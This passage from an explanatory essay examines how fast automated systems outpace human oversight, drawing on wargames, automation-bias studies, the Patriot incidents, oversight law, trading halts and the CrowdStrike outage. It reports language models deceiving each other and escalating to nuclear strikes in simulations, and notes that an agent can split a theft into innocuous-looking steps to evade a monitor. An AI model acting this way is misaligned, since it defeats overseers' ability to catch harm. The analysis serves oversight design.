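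No flash war is publicly known to have happened. The Patriot batteries in Iraq misidentified aircraft, but the aircraft they hit were from their own side and did not shoot back. Weapons also take time to travel, and most warships carry only enough missiles for a short fight, so an exchange between boats could end before it became a war.

Governments can also choose not to retaliate for a loss. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. He said that killing people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Leaders might find it easier to stop a flash war if its first casualties were machines rather than, say, passengers on a ferry.

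### What war games have found

In a war game, people or programs play the two sides of an imagined conflict. War games can show how a conflict might escalate, but not how likely that is, because the designers choose the crisis and the consequences of each move.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested the effect of automation in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players managed a future crisis in which China faced the United States and its allies, and both sides had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how autonomous their forces were to signal resolve, much as the game of chicken would predict. Machines seemed likely to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that an opponent wanted to de-escalate.

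RAND described the study as exploratory. The players had to imagine how the systems would behave, and no comparison game ran the same crisis with forces that waited for human approval, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from speed. Other evidence suggests that uncrewed systems can have a calming effect. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security professionals escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. People controlled the drones and made all the decisions, so the result is evidence about how leaders respond to a loss, not about whether automated forces would cause one.

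More recent games put language models in charge. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run one fictional country each for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent actions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been through safety training, which no sensible government would use this way.

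Those simulations had no human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly in some of the actions they chose. A model that usually gives sensible answers may therefore still be a poor substitute for a commander in a real crisis.

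Some models are also much more likely to escalate than others, as Jensen and colleagues (2025) found when they gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. A government's choice of supplier could therefore make the advice it receives more or less aggressive, though a model's answer to a single question is weak evidence of how it would behave after ten rounds against an opponent.

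In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games with repeated rounds. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in, although some reduced their level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline. The models could think ahead and deceive each other, so they did not escalate merely by mistake.

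These results are a good reason not to let such models decide on the use of force, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. A model may treat the exercise as a game to win because nobody dies in it, and developers have since replaced all three models. The language-model games also advanced in turns, with no time limit on each side's answer. A person could review every move while a model escalated over several simulated days, and in that case the problem would be the model's judgement rather than its speed.

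## Can a person supervise a system that acts faster than they do?

A person may have the authority to overrule a system but be unable to do so in practice. She may notice a problem too late, or notice it in time but not know what to do. She may also have approved so many correct recommendations that she approves a wrong one without checking it. Lawmakers and military officials write rules about who must be able to intervene, but whether that person can do so in time depends on human attention, memory and trust. Psychologists studied all three in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed.

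### The operator's impossible task

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She examined industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate, including the hardest ones.

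The operator then gets little practice, so her manual skills and her knowledge of how the plant behaves fade. Yet she will take over only when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual treatment, so she has to be more skilled than an ordinary operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

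Besides skill, an operator needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once must do so with very little information.

The computer can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and the controller pumps in more water to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the pump reaches its limit, and by then most of the intervention window has passed.

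Checking the computer's decisions as it makes them is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and she has no reliable standard for that if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

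An engineer could design the computer to make decisions using methods and at a pace that the operator can follow. Bainbridge accepted that this might be less efficient. A chemical company may be able to accept lower efficiency, but a trading firm or a warship's crew would lose the speed they wanted the computer for.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and it overstates the difficulty in some cases. For example, an operator can see that a tank is overflowing without following the controller's calculations. But *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three fields that depend on complex technology and found that the problems Bainbridge described had persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

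### Attention and trust

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch such a display effectively for more than half an hour. This is a little too strong, because the volunteers still caught three-quarters of the jumps, but missing the rest would be unacceptable if each one meant that a missile was about to launch at the wrong aircraft.

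An alarm can monitor the process, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee their attention, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought monitoring was one of the worst kinds of job, very boring but with a lot of responsibility.

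Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, either by following it when other evidence contradicts it or by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed that it was wrong.

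Wrong suggestions from a computer mislead experts less often than beginners, but they still mislead experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

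Telling people to be more suspicious of a computer can also make results worse. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators had a computer's help but still made every decision themselves. Checking the computer added to their work, and the overall results were worse than without it.

### How long people take to regain control

Researchers have measured how long people need to take over from an automated car. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while a volunteer reads or watches a film. An alarm sounds, and the researchers record how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and were quicker if they had already practised a takeover.

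Most of those drivers were responding to an urgent situation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead told 26 drivers to resume control when they felt ready, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. A designer who plans for the average driver would therefore leave many people too little time.

Drivers also take longer to drive well again than to put their hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation switched off. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35.

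These drivers were controlling one vehicle on a road they could see, using a skill they practised most days. An analyst who takes over from a security agent has to learn what the agent has already done, perhaps across hundreds of machines, and she may never have done its job by hand. Her takeover time is probably much closer to the plant operator's 15 to 30 minutes than to the driver's 35 seconds.

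### How many reviewers a thousand agents need

A company can avoid constant monitoring by having software flag suspicious actions for people to review. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents that each take two actions a minute, or 120,000 an hour in total. If the software flags 1% of them, reviewers receive 1,200 an hour. At three minutes each, these take 60 hours to review, so the company needs 60 reviewers working without a break.

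Sixty is a minimum, because flags don't arrive evenly and a team with no spare capacity never works off the backlog from a busy spell. Keeping sixty people on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take about 250 employees working 40 hours each.

The easiest way to reduce that number is to flag fewer actions, but the software will then miss more harmful ones. In the table, 12 of the 120,000 actions each hour are assumed to be harmful. The software gives every action a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow bell curves of equal width. The average harmful action scores three standard deviations above the average harmless one, which would make this a good detector. Reviewers are also assumed to judge every flagged action correctly.

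| Share of harmless actions flagged | Reviewers needed | Harmful actions missed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 600 | about 0.5 |
| 1% | 60 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 6 |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 9 |

Flagging 0.1% of actions instead of 1% reduces the number of reviewers needed by 54 but doubles the number of harmful actions that nobody sees. Even more could be missed in practice, because an agent that breaks a theft into many ordinary-looking steps lowers each step's score, making it less likely to be flagged.

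The least realistic assumption is that reviewers judge perfectly. At 1%, only about one flagged action in 130 is harmful, so a reviewer who checks 20 an hour sees a harmful one about every six or seven hours, or roughly once a shift. Mackworth's volunteers did badly at this sort of task. After a long run of harmless flags, a reviewer also learns to expect the next one to be harmless.

If each agent has to wait for approval of its flagged actions, the delay is fairly small as long as there are enough reviewers to prevent a queue. The average agent has 1.2 flagged actions an hour and waits three minutes for each, or 6% of its time. A company whose agents process invoices could probably accept that, but one whose agents are fighting off an intruder might not, since three minutes is far longer than the fastest breakout time.

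### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors. American crews were nominally in charge when their Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq. Official investigators found that the crews had too little time and information to correct the system, and that the army had trained them to trust it.

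The British Board of Inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, whose summary the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, and its flight path met the computer's criteria for such a missile, which were broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no answer, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The crew believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

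The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, some 260 times as long as it takes to press a button at an expected signal. That gave them plenty of time to react but little time to check the computer's classification. Their main communications equipment was still in transit, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

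In the second incident, on 2 April, the crew may not have known that they were firing. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered only that the launchers be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and launched two interceptors at what it had wrongly identified as a ballistic missile. The interceptors killed the pilot of the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in January 2005. The board described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for, but Iraq launched few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the area had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft.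 Even if only one in a million went wrong, a couple of aircraft would be lost.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control through new software, displays and training. These changes could have helped the Tornado's crew, because a minute may be long enough to check a track if the operator has a working link to headquarters. They would help less when operators face 20 missiles at once.

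### Whether human approval makes fast systems worse

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, argue against responding to faster warfare with more human involvement, because people who have to approve decisions at a machine's pace will make the whole system worse. The title refers to a scene in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps accelerating. They eat or hide the ones they miss, so the supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

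Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise when sensors and uncrewed weapons give them more decisions than they can consider. Each delay makes the next recommendation more out of date, so a backlog forms. Officers can ask for help, but their colleagues are just as busy, and military culture discourages giving up.

An officer might bundle decisions, for example by approving a plan with 40 targets in two minutes, which leaves three seconds for each. She would formally be in the loop, but the software would have made the individual choices. She might also accept its recommendations without proper scrutiny. Or she might change its settings without permission, so that it shows her less information or handles more cases by itself. A supervisor of the 1,000 agents could clear a backlog this way by lowering the share of actions that the software flags, and her managers might then conclude that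 she could supervise more agents.

These shortcuts are dangerous partly because they conceal the problem. Hill and Gerras, citing Perrow, add that the shortcuts make accidents more likely. They conclude that armed forces will probably end up with weapons that decide to kill without human intervention, and that an AI designed to limit harm to people might even make more compassionate choices than an officer with an AI adviser.

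Their best evidence comes from reported interviews with Israeli intelligence officers who used Lavender, an AI system that selected people as bombing targets in Gaza. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Another said 36,000 more targets were waiting. Reviewing those would take 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 1,800 hours at three minutes each. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts and says its analysts must verify targets independently.

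If the testimony is accurate, it is good evidence that officers under pressure defer to software, but it doesn't show that combat was too fast for people. The pressure came from the number of targets, and commanders could have relieved it by accepting fewer strikes. Hill and Gerras assume that officers will be unable to take more time to decide, which is true in a missile attack but often false when their own side has produced the queue of targets. They also give no comparison in which a force without human approval did better, and their suggestion about compassionate machines is conjecture.

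In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that software that only advises commanders deserves as much attention as autonomous weapons. Commanders who use it are still formally in charge of the use of force, but time pressure, the limits of human thinking and the system's opacity can leave them with little influence over what happens.

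American military planners have started to prepare for people to initiate fewer actions. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be consistent with the revision, whose new chapter is about the future. But monitoring is the task Bainbridge and Mackworth found people least suited to.

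### When people catch what machines miss

Hill and Gerras are right that combining people and machines doesn't automatically give the best of both. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

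People are most useful when they have information the machine lacks. On 7 October 2008, a faulty unit on Qantas Flight 72 sent the Airbus's flight computers false data about the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The computers twice pushed the nose down. The pilots could see and feel that the aircraft had been flying level, so they pulled it out of each dive and landed safely at an airfield in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the aircraft lost 650 feet in the first dive and that 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

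The pilots could not intervene in time to prevent most of the injuries, which happened within moments of the first dive, but they could save the aircraft because it had thousands of feet to fall. They also had manual controls that they had practised using. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had little independent information, since almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it.

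A human check is probably worth the delay when the reviewer has information the software lacks and the harm develops slowly enough for her to act. If she sees only a summary that the same software generated, her review still causes a delay but may have little benefit.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and detect when it behaves abnormally. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, although the radiologists' results suggest that awareness will not be enough.

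These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Under this law, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

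If software disconnects a district from an overloaded grid within 200 milliseconds, nobody can veto the disconnection. An engineer could still restore the district's power and stop the software from disconnecting a second district. The developer could argue that this is enough, because the article requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate" and match the system's risks and autonomy.

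That argument is much weaker if the first action does permanent harm. A stop button that works only afterwards can't prevent it, and Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer would then have to limit what the system can do, or make it wait. No court has yet had to decide how much time a person needs to oversee a system "effectively".

The Act sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which rules out any use where the decision cannot wait for them.

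Many of the fastest systems fall outside Article 14. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Trading programs are not on its list of high-risk uses, and under its preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

### What American military policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a Phalanx crew's decision to switch the gun to automatic can meet this requirement. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the crew's intentions, or stop or prompt them for further instructions. The directive also calls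 for realistic testing, displays that trained operators can easily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions off.

A weapon can therefore comply even when nobody could intervene during a single engagement. Compliance is more doubtful for weapons the directive calls "operator-supervised", which its glossary defines as systems whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If the first interceptor hits an airliner three seconds after launch, an operator who needs ten seconds to intervene cannot prevent the damage, however prominent the off switch is, though she may be able to prevent a second launch.

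Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. But it exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they select only objects such as missiles, not people, as targets. Supervision is hardest during these attacks, because the operator has the least time and the most targets. The exemption is understandable, though, because everyone on a ship could die if its defence is too slow. Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary legal reviews and tests.

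The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it sets no standard for software that strikes back at another country's network within milliseconds. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points to another possible gap. It argues for treating the whole chain of software that finds, selects and attacks a target as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

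Officials may soon change these rules. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, but the latest publicly known version is still the one from January 2023. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, an earlier order requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models implied that the department would also reassess its previous restraints.

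Officials on three of ten US military AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines encourage such monitoring. The finding comes from a survey that the US Government Accountability Office published in October 2026, covering projects that included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. The office responsible for helping these officials was also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still arrange for monitoring before anyone uses the systems in combat.

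## Which safeguards work when nobody can react in time?

If an automated process is too fast for anyone to supervise, people have to decide beforehand how to limit the damage. To meet the condition D + U + C + A ≤ W, they can let software detect and respond to problems, or they can lengthen the intervention window, *W*. They can also make the harm reversible, so that repairs can wait until the process is over. The table sorts six common safeguards by these three approaches.

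| Safeguard | How it works | What it changes | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Halts or slows activity that crosses a set limit | Responds faster than people, then gives them time | It halts harmless activity |
| Pre-authorised containment | Software isolates a suspect machine or account without asking | Responds faster than people | It isolates the wrong machine |
| Rate limit | Caps what one account or program can do per minute | Lengthens the window | An attacker uses many accounts |
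| Separated networks | Parts of a system have no direct connection | Lengthens the window | Somebody has left a connection open |
| Staged release | A few machines get a change before the rest | Lengthens the window | The fault appears only later |
| Backups | Copies let people restore what they lost | Makes harm reversible | The attacker destroys the copies too |

### Trading halts

Stock markets have the longest public record of automatic halts. During the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause may have helped the futures market recover. US exchanges later adopted a rule for individual shares called *limit up-limit down*. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the average is $50, nobody can buy or sell the share below $47.50 or above $52.50, however fast the orders arrive. If the price stays at the edge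 of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

The rule prevents trades at a penny, but not the smaller jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted, which could be as little as 0.8%. It can also cause confusion in related markets. On 24 August 2015, a turbulent opening set off nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders who could not see current prices for the shares in a fund had trouble judging what the fund was worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

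Another rule halts the whole market. Exchanges adopted it after the crash of October 1987, and before 2020 it had stopped trading only once, in 1997, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. All US trading in shares and share options now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A 20% fall ends trading for the day at any hour.

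The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread (*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt in New York | Index at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. But on three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This doesn't show that the halts failed, because they are meant to give people time to think, and prices may have had good reason to fall. Still, nobody knows what would have happened without a halt, and the Working Group that judged the halts consisted of the exchanges and their regulatory body, with advisers from trading and investment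 firms.

These halts are also weak evidence about events too fast for people to react to, because investors had been worrying about the virus for weeks. Futures prices had hit their overnight limits before three of the halts. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, but the reasons for selling had built up over the weekend.

The exchanges had to practise stopping together, which opposing armed forces do not do. While preparing for a rehearsal in 2019, the exchanges found that they planned to reopen differently on the morning after a day-long halt. They agreed on a common procedure the following March. After the 2020 halts, the futures exchange arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares, so that share traders would have a recent price to go by.

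### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A trading halt may bring on the fall it is meant to interrupt. Consider a fund that has to sell some shares today. Selling at once will cost it 0.5%, because the market is nervous, but being unable to sell during a halt would cost it 3%. If *p* is the probability of a halt, the fund should sell at once when

**p × 3% > 0.5%**

or when *p* is above about 17%. As the index approaches the threshold, *p* rises and more funds decide to sell, which pushes the index closer still. Economists call this the magnet effect.

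The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, as the magnet effect predicts, although bad news could have the same result. It also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's reply that on three of the four days the market had stabilised near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day. Researchers at the exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is evidence against the magnet effect. The WFE represents the exchanges that run the halts, but its researchers used detailed trading records.

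In theory, the effect of circuit breakers depends on what traders know. Chen and his co-authors simulated a market with and without a circuit breaker and found that the breaker generally lowered prices, according to MIT Sloan. The MIT Golub Center notes that circuit breakers do better in models where some traders have information that others lack.

In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour, paused, and reached 7% within a couple of minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that night. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had to hurry before trading closed for the day.

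An intruder who expects software to cut off her access has a similar incentive to take her most damaging action early. Network defenders can make this harder by keeping their cutoff thresholds secret, whereas an exchange has to publish its thresholds.

### Containment without asking, and the cost of false alarms

With pre-authorised containment, managers decide in advance what software may do by itself. According to ExecutiveBiz, a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton recommends letting software automatically isolate compromised systems, block malicious traffic and revoke suspicious access, within set thresholds. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a lack of authority to act is a bigger problem for many organisations than a lack of data, and reports that people in simulated attacks hesitate under pressure.

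Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits from this advice. But the advice is hard to reject when an intruder can reach a second machine in 27 seconds, because no approval process is that fast.

The main difficulty is that attacks are rare. A large company might record 10 million events on its network in a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the harmless ones. If the software responds to every flag, it makes

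**10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true stops**

and

**9,999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,000 false stops.**

About 99 in 100 stops are mistakes, even though the detector wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless events. For half the stops to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one in a million.

Automatic stops may still be worthwhile if false stops do little harm. With about 101 false stops for every true one, they save money when the average attack would have cost more than 101 times as much as a false stop. If a false stop disconnects an employee's laptop for an hour and costs $50, the average attack would have to cost more than about $5,050, which is low for the theft of a customer database. If a false stop takes a hospital's patient records offline, the same detector could do more harm than the intruders. So software can have wide authority over small, reversible actions but much less over large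 ones.

Having a second detector check each flag would help. If it dismissed 99% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones, about 10 false stops and 9.4 true ones would remain each day. That assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both were trained on similar data. The check also has to finish before the intruder moves on.

False alarms tend to arrive together, for instance after a faulty update. A company can limit the disruption by letting its security software isolate up to, say, 100 machines an hour before a person has to approve any more. But a real worm would also reach that limit, perhaps within seconds.

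### How an attacker can exploit automatic stops

An attacker can use a company's own defences to damage it. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. If the limit is five, an attacker who knows none of the passwords can lock out 10,000 employees with 50,000 wrong guesses, which takes a little over eight minutes at 100 a second.

Attackers can also disguise where their traffic comes from. If a hospital's firewall blocks any address that seems to be attacking it, someone who can forge the address of its blood-testing laboratory can make the firewall block the hospital's own test results. A third party could use the same trick to make one government's software strike back at another government.

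A patient attacker may prefer to make the stops useless. She can set off false alarms for a week, wait for tired staff to raise the threshold, and then start the attack. Or she can find out the threshold and stay below it. If the software reacts when an account copies 500 files an hour, she can copy 400 an hour and still take 9,600 a day.

Defenders can exempt essential machines, such as the laboratory's, from automatic blocking, but then it won't stop an intruder who takes over one of them. Slowing down repeated login attempts from one source is often safer than locking the account, because the employee can still log in from her own computer. An attacker who controls thousands of computers can get around this by making a few password guesses from each.

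### Slowing the process down

Rate limits don't require software to recognise an attack. If an account can pay out at most *r* dollars a minute and people need *T* minutes to stop a theft, an attacker who controls *k* accounts can take at most

**r × T × k**

If each account has a limit of $10,000 a minute and the team needs 40 minutes to respond, one stolen account can lose $400,000 and ten can lose $4 million. A cap on the company's total payments would limit the combined loss, but it might also hold up wages on payday. A limit works only if it blocks transactions that exceed it, which Knight Capital's did not do.

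Separating networks gives people more time to react by slowing the spread of a disturbance from one network to another. But networks are often less separate than their owners believe. In January 2003 the Slammer worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, so the failure was not dangerous. Separation also delays security updates and warnings.

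Staged release slows a company's own changes. The company sends an update to a few machines, waits to see whether they keep working, and only then sends it to more. One of the largest computer failures on record happened because a security company did not release an update in stages.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches for signs of intrusion on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company tests new versions of the program extensively, then releases them to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which defines the behaviour Falcon looks for, went to every customer at once so that Falcon could keep up with new threats, and customers could not control when it arrived.

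On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a content update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Its automatic checker had approved the update because of a bug in the checker. The update made CrowdStrike's Falcon software try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it.

By then the faulty CrowdStrike update had put more than 8 million Windows machines into a loop of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated 8.5 million. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, which supports Caton's concern that making machines alike lets one fault spread through all of them.

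CrowdStrike had reason to trust the process because the same kind of content had passed a stress test in March and four earlier updates had worked. As with Power Peg at Knight Capital, the long period without trouble meant only that the conditions for a failure had not yet occurred.

Staged release would probably have prevented most of the damage. CrowdStrike could have sent the update to 0.1% of the 8.5 million machines, then to 1%, 10% and finally all of them, waiting an hour between stages. Even if it had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw the update, only 1% of the machines, about 85,000, would have received it. If CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before the second stage, only 8,500 would have.

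The last customers would have waited three hours for the update. Such a delay can matter when criminals take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they break into to others. But this update was meant to collect information, not block a known attack, so a delay would have done little harm. A company could keep a faster route for emergencies, though its staff would be tempted to call many updates emergencies.

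CrowdStrike promised to release this content in stages and to give customers more control over it. By 6 August it had added deployment layers and acceptance checks, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). These measures should catch an immediate crash, but they are less likely to catch a fault that appears only after a month or only when a million machines contact the same server.

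### Making the harm reversible

Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed, because many of them could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Repairing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each would take one person more than 2 million hours, or about 1,000 working years. Thousands of technicians shared the work. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update.

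Whether harm can be reversed depends on who suffers it as well as on what happened to the data. The damage to the machines was largely reversible, but passengers who missed a funeral could not attend it later, and a hospital could not perform an operation on the day it had planned.

Backups work only if the attacker cannot reach them. The shipping company Maersk recovered from NotPetya partly because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of an essential directory off its network, according to Greenberg. Companies can protect some copies deliberately by keeping them disconnected or on systems that prevent changes for a fixed period. They also need to keep copies long enough. If an intruder has been altering records for 20 days and the company keeps backups for 14, it no longer has a clean copy.

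Delay can also make an action reversible. A bank that holds every payment to a new recipient for 24 hours gives its customer a day to cancel a fraudulent one. The hold also delays legitimate payments, so banks tend to reserve it for large or unusual sums.

The prospect of reversal can make a market crash worse. After the flash crash of 2010, exchanges cancelled the trades of some buyers who had taken a risk when hardly anyone else would. If buyers expect an exchange to cancel their purchases next time, they may stay out of the market, which would make prices fall further. An exchange can reduce this problem by announcing in advance which trades it will cancel.

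### Hotlines and agreed limits between rivals

These safeguards all work less well between hostile countries, but rivals can still agree on ways to communicate and on actions their software will not take.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Each side could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

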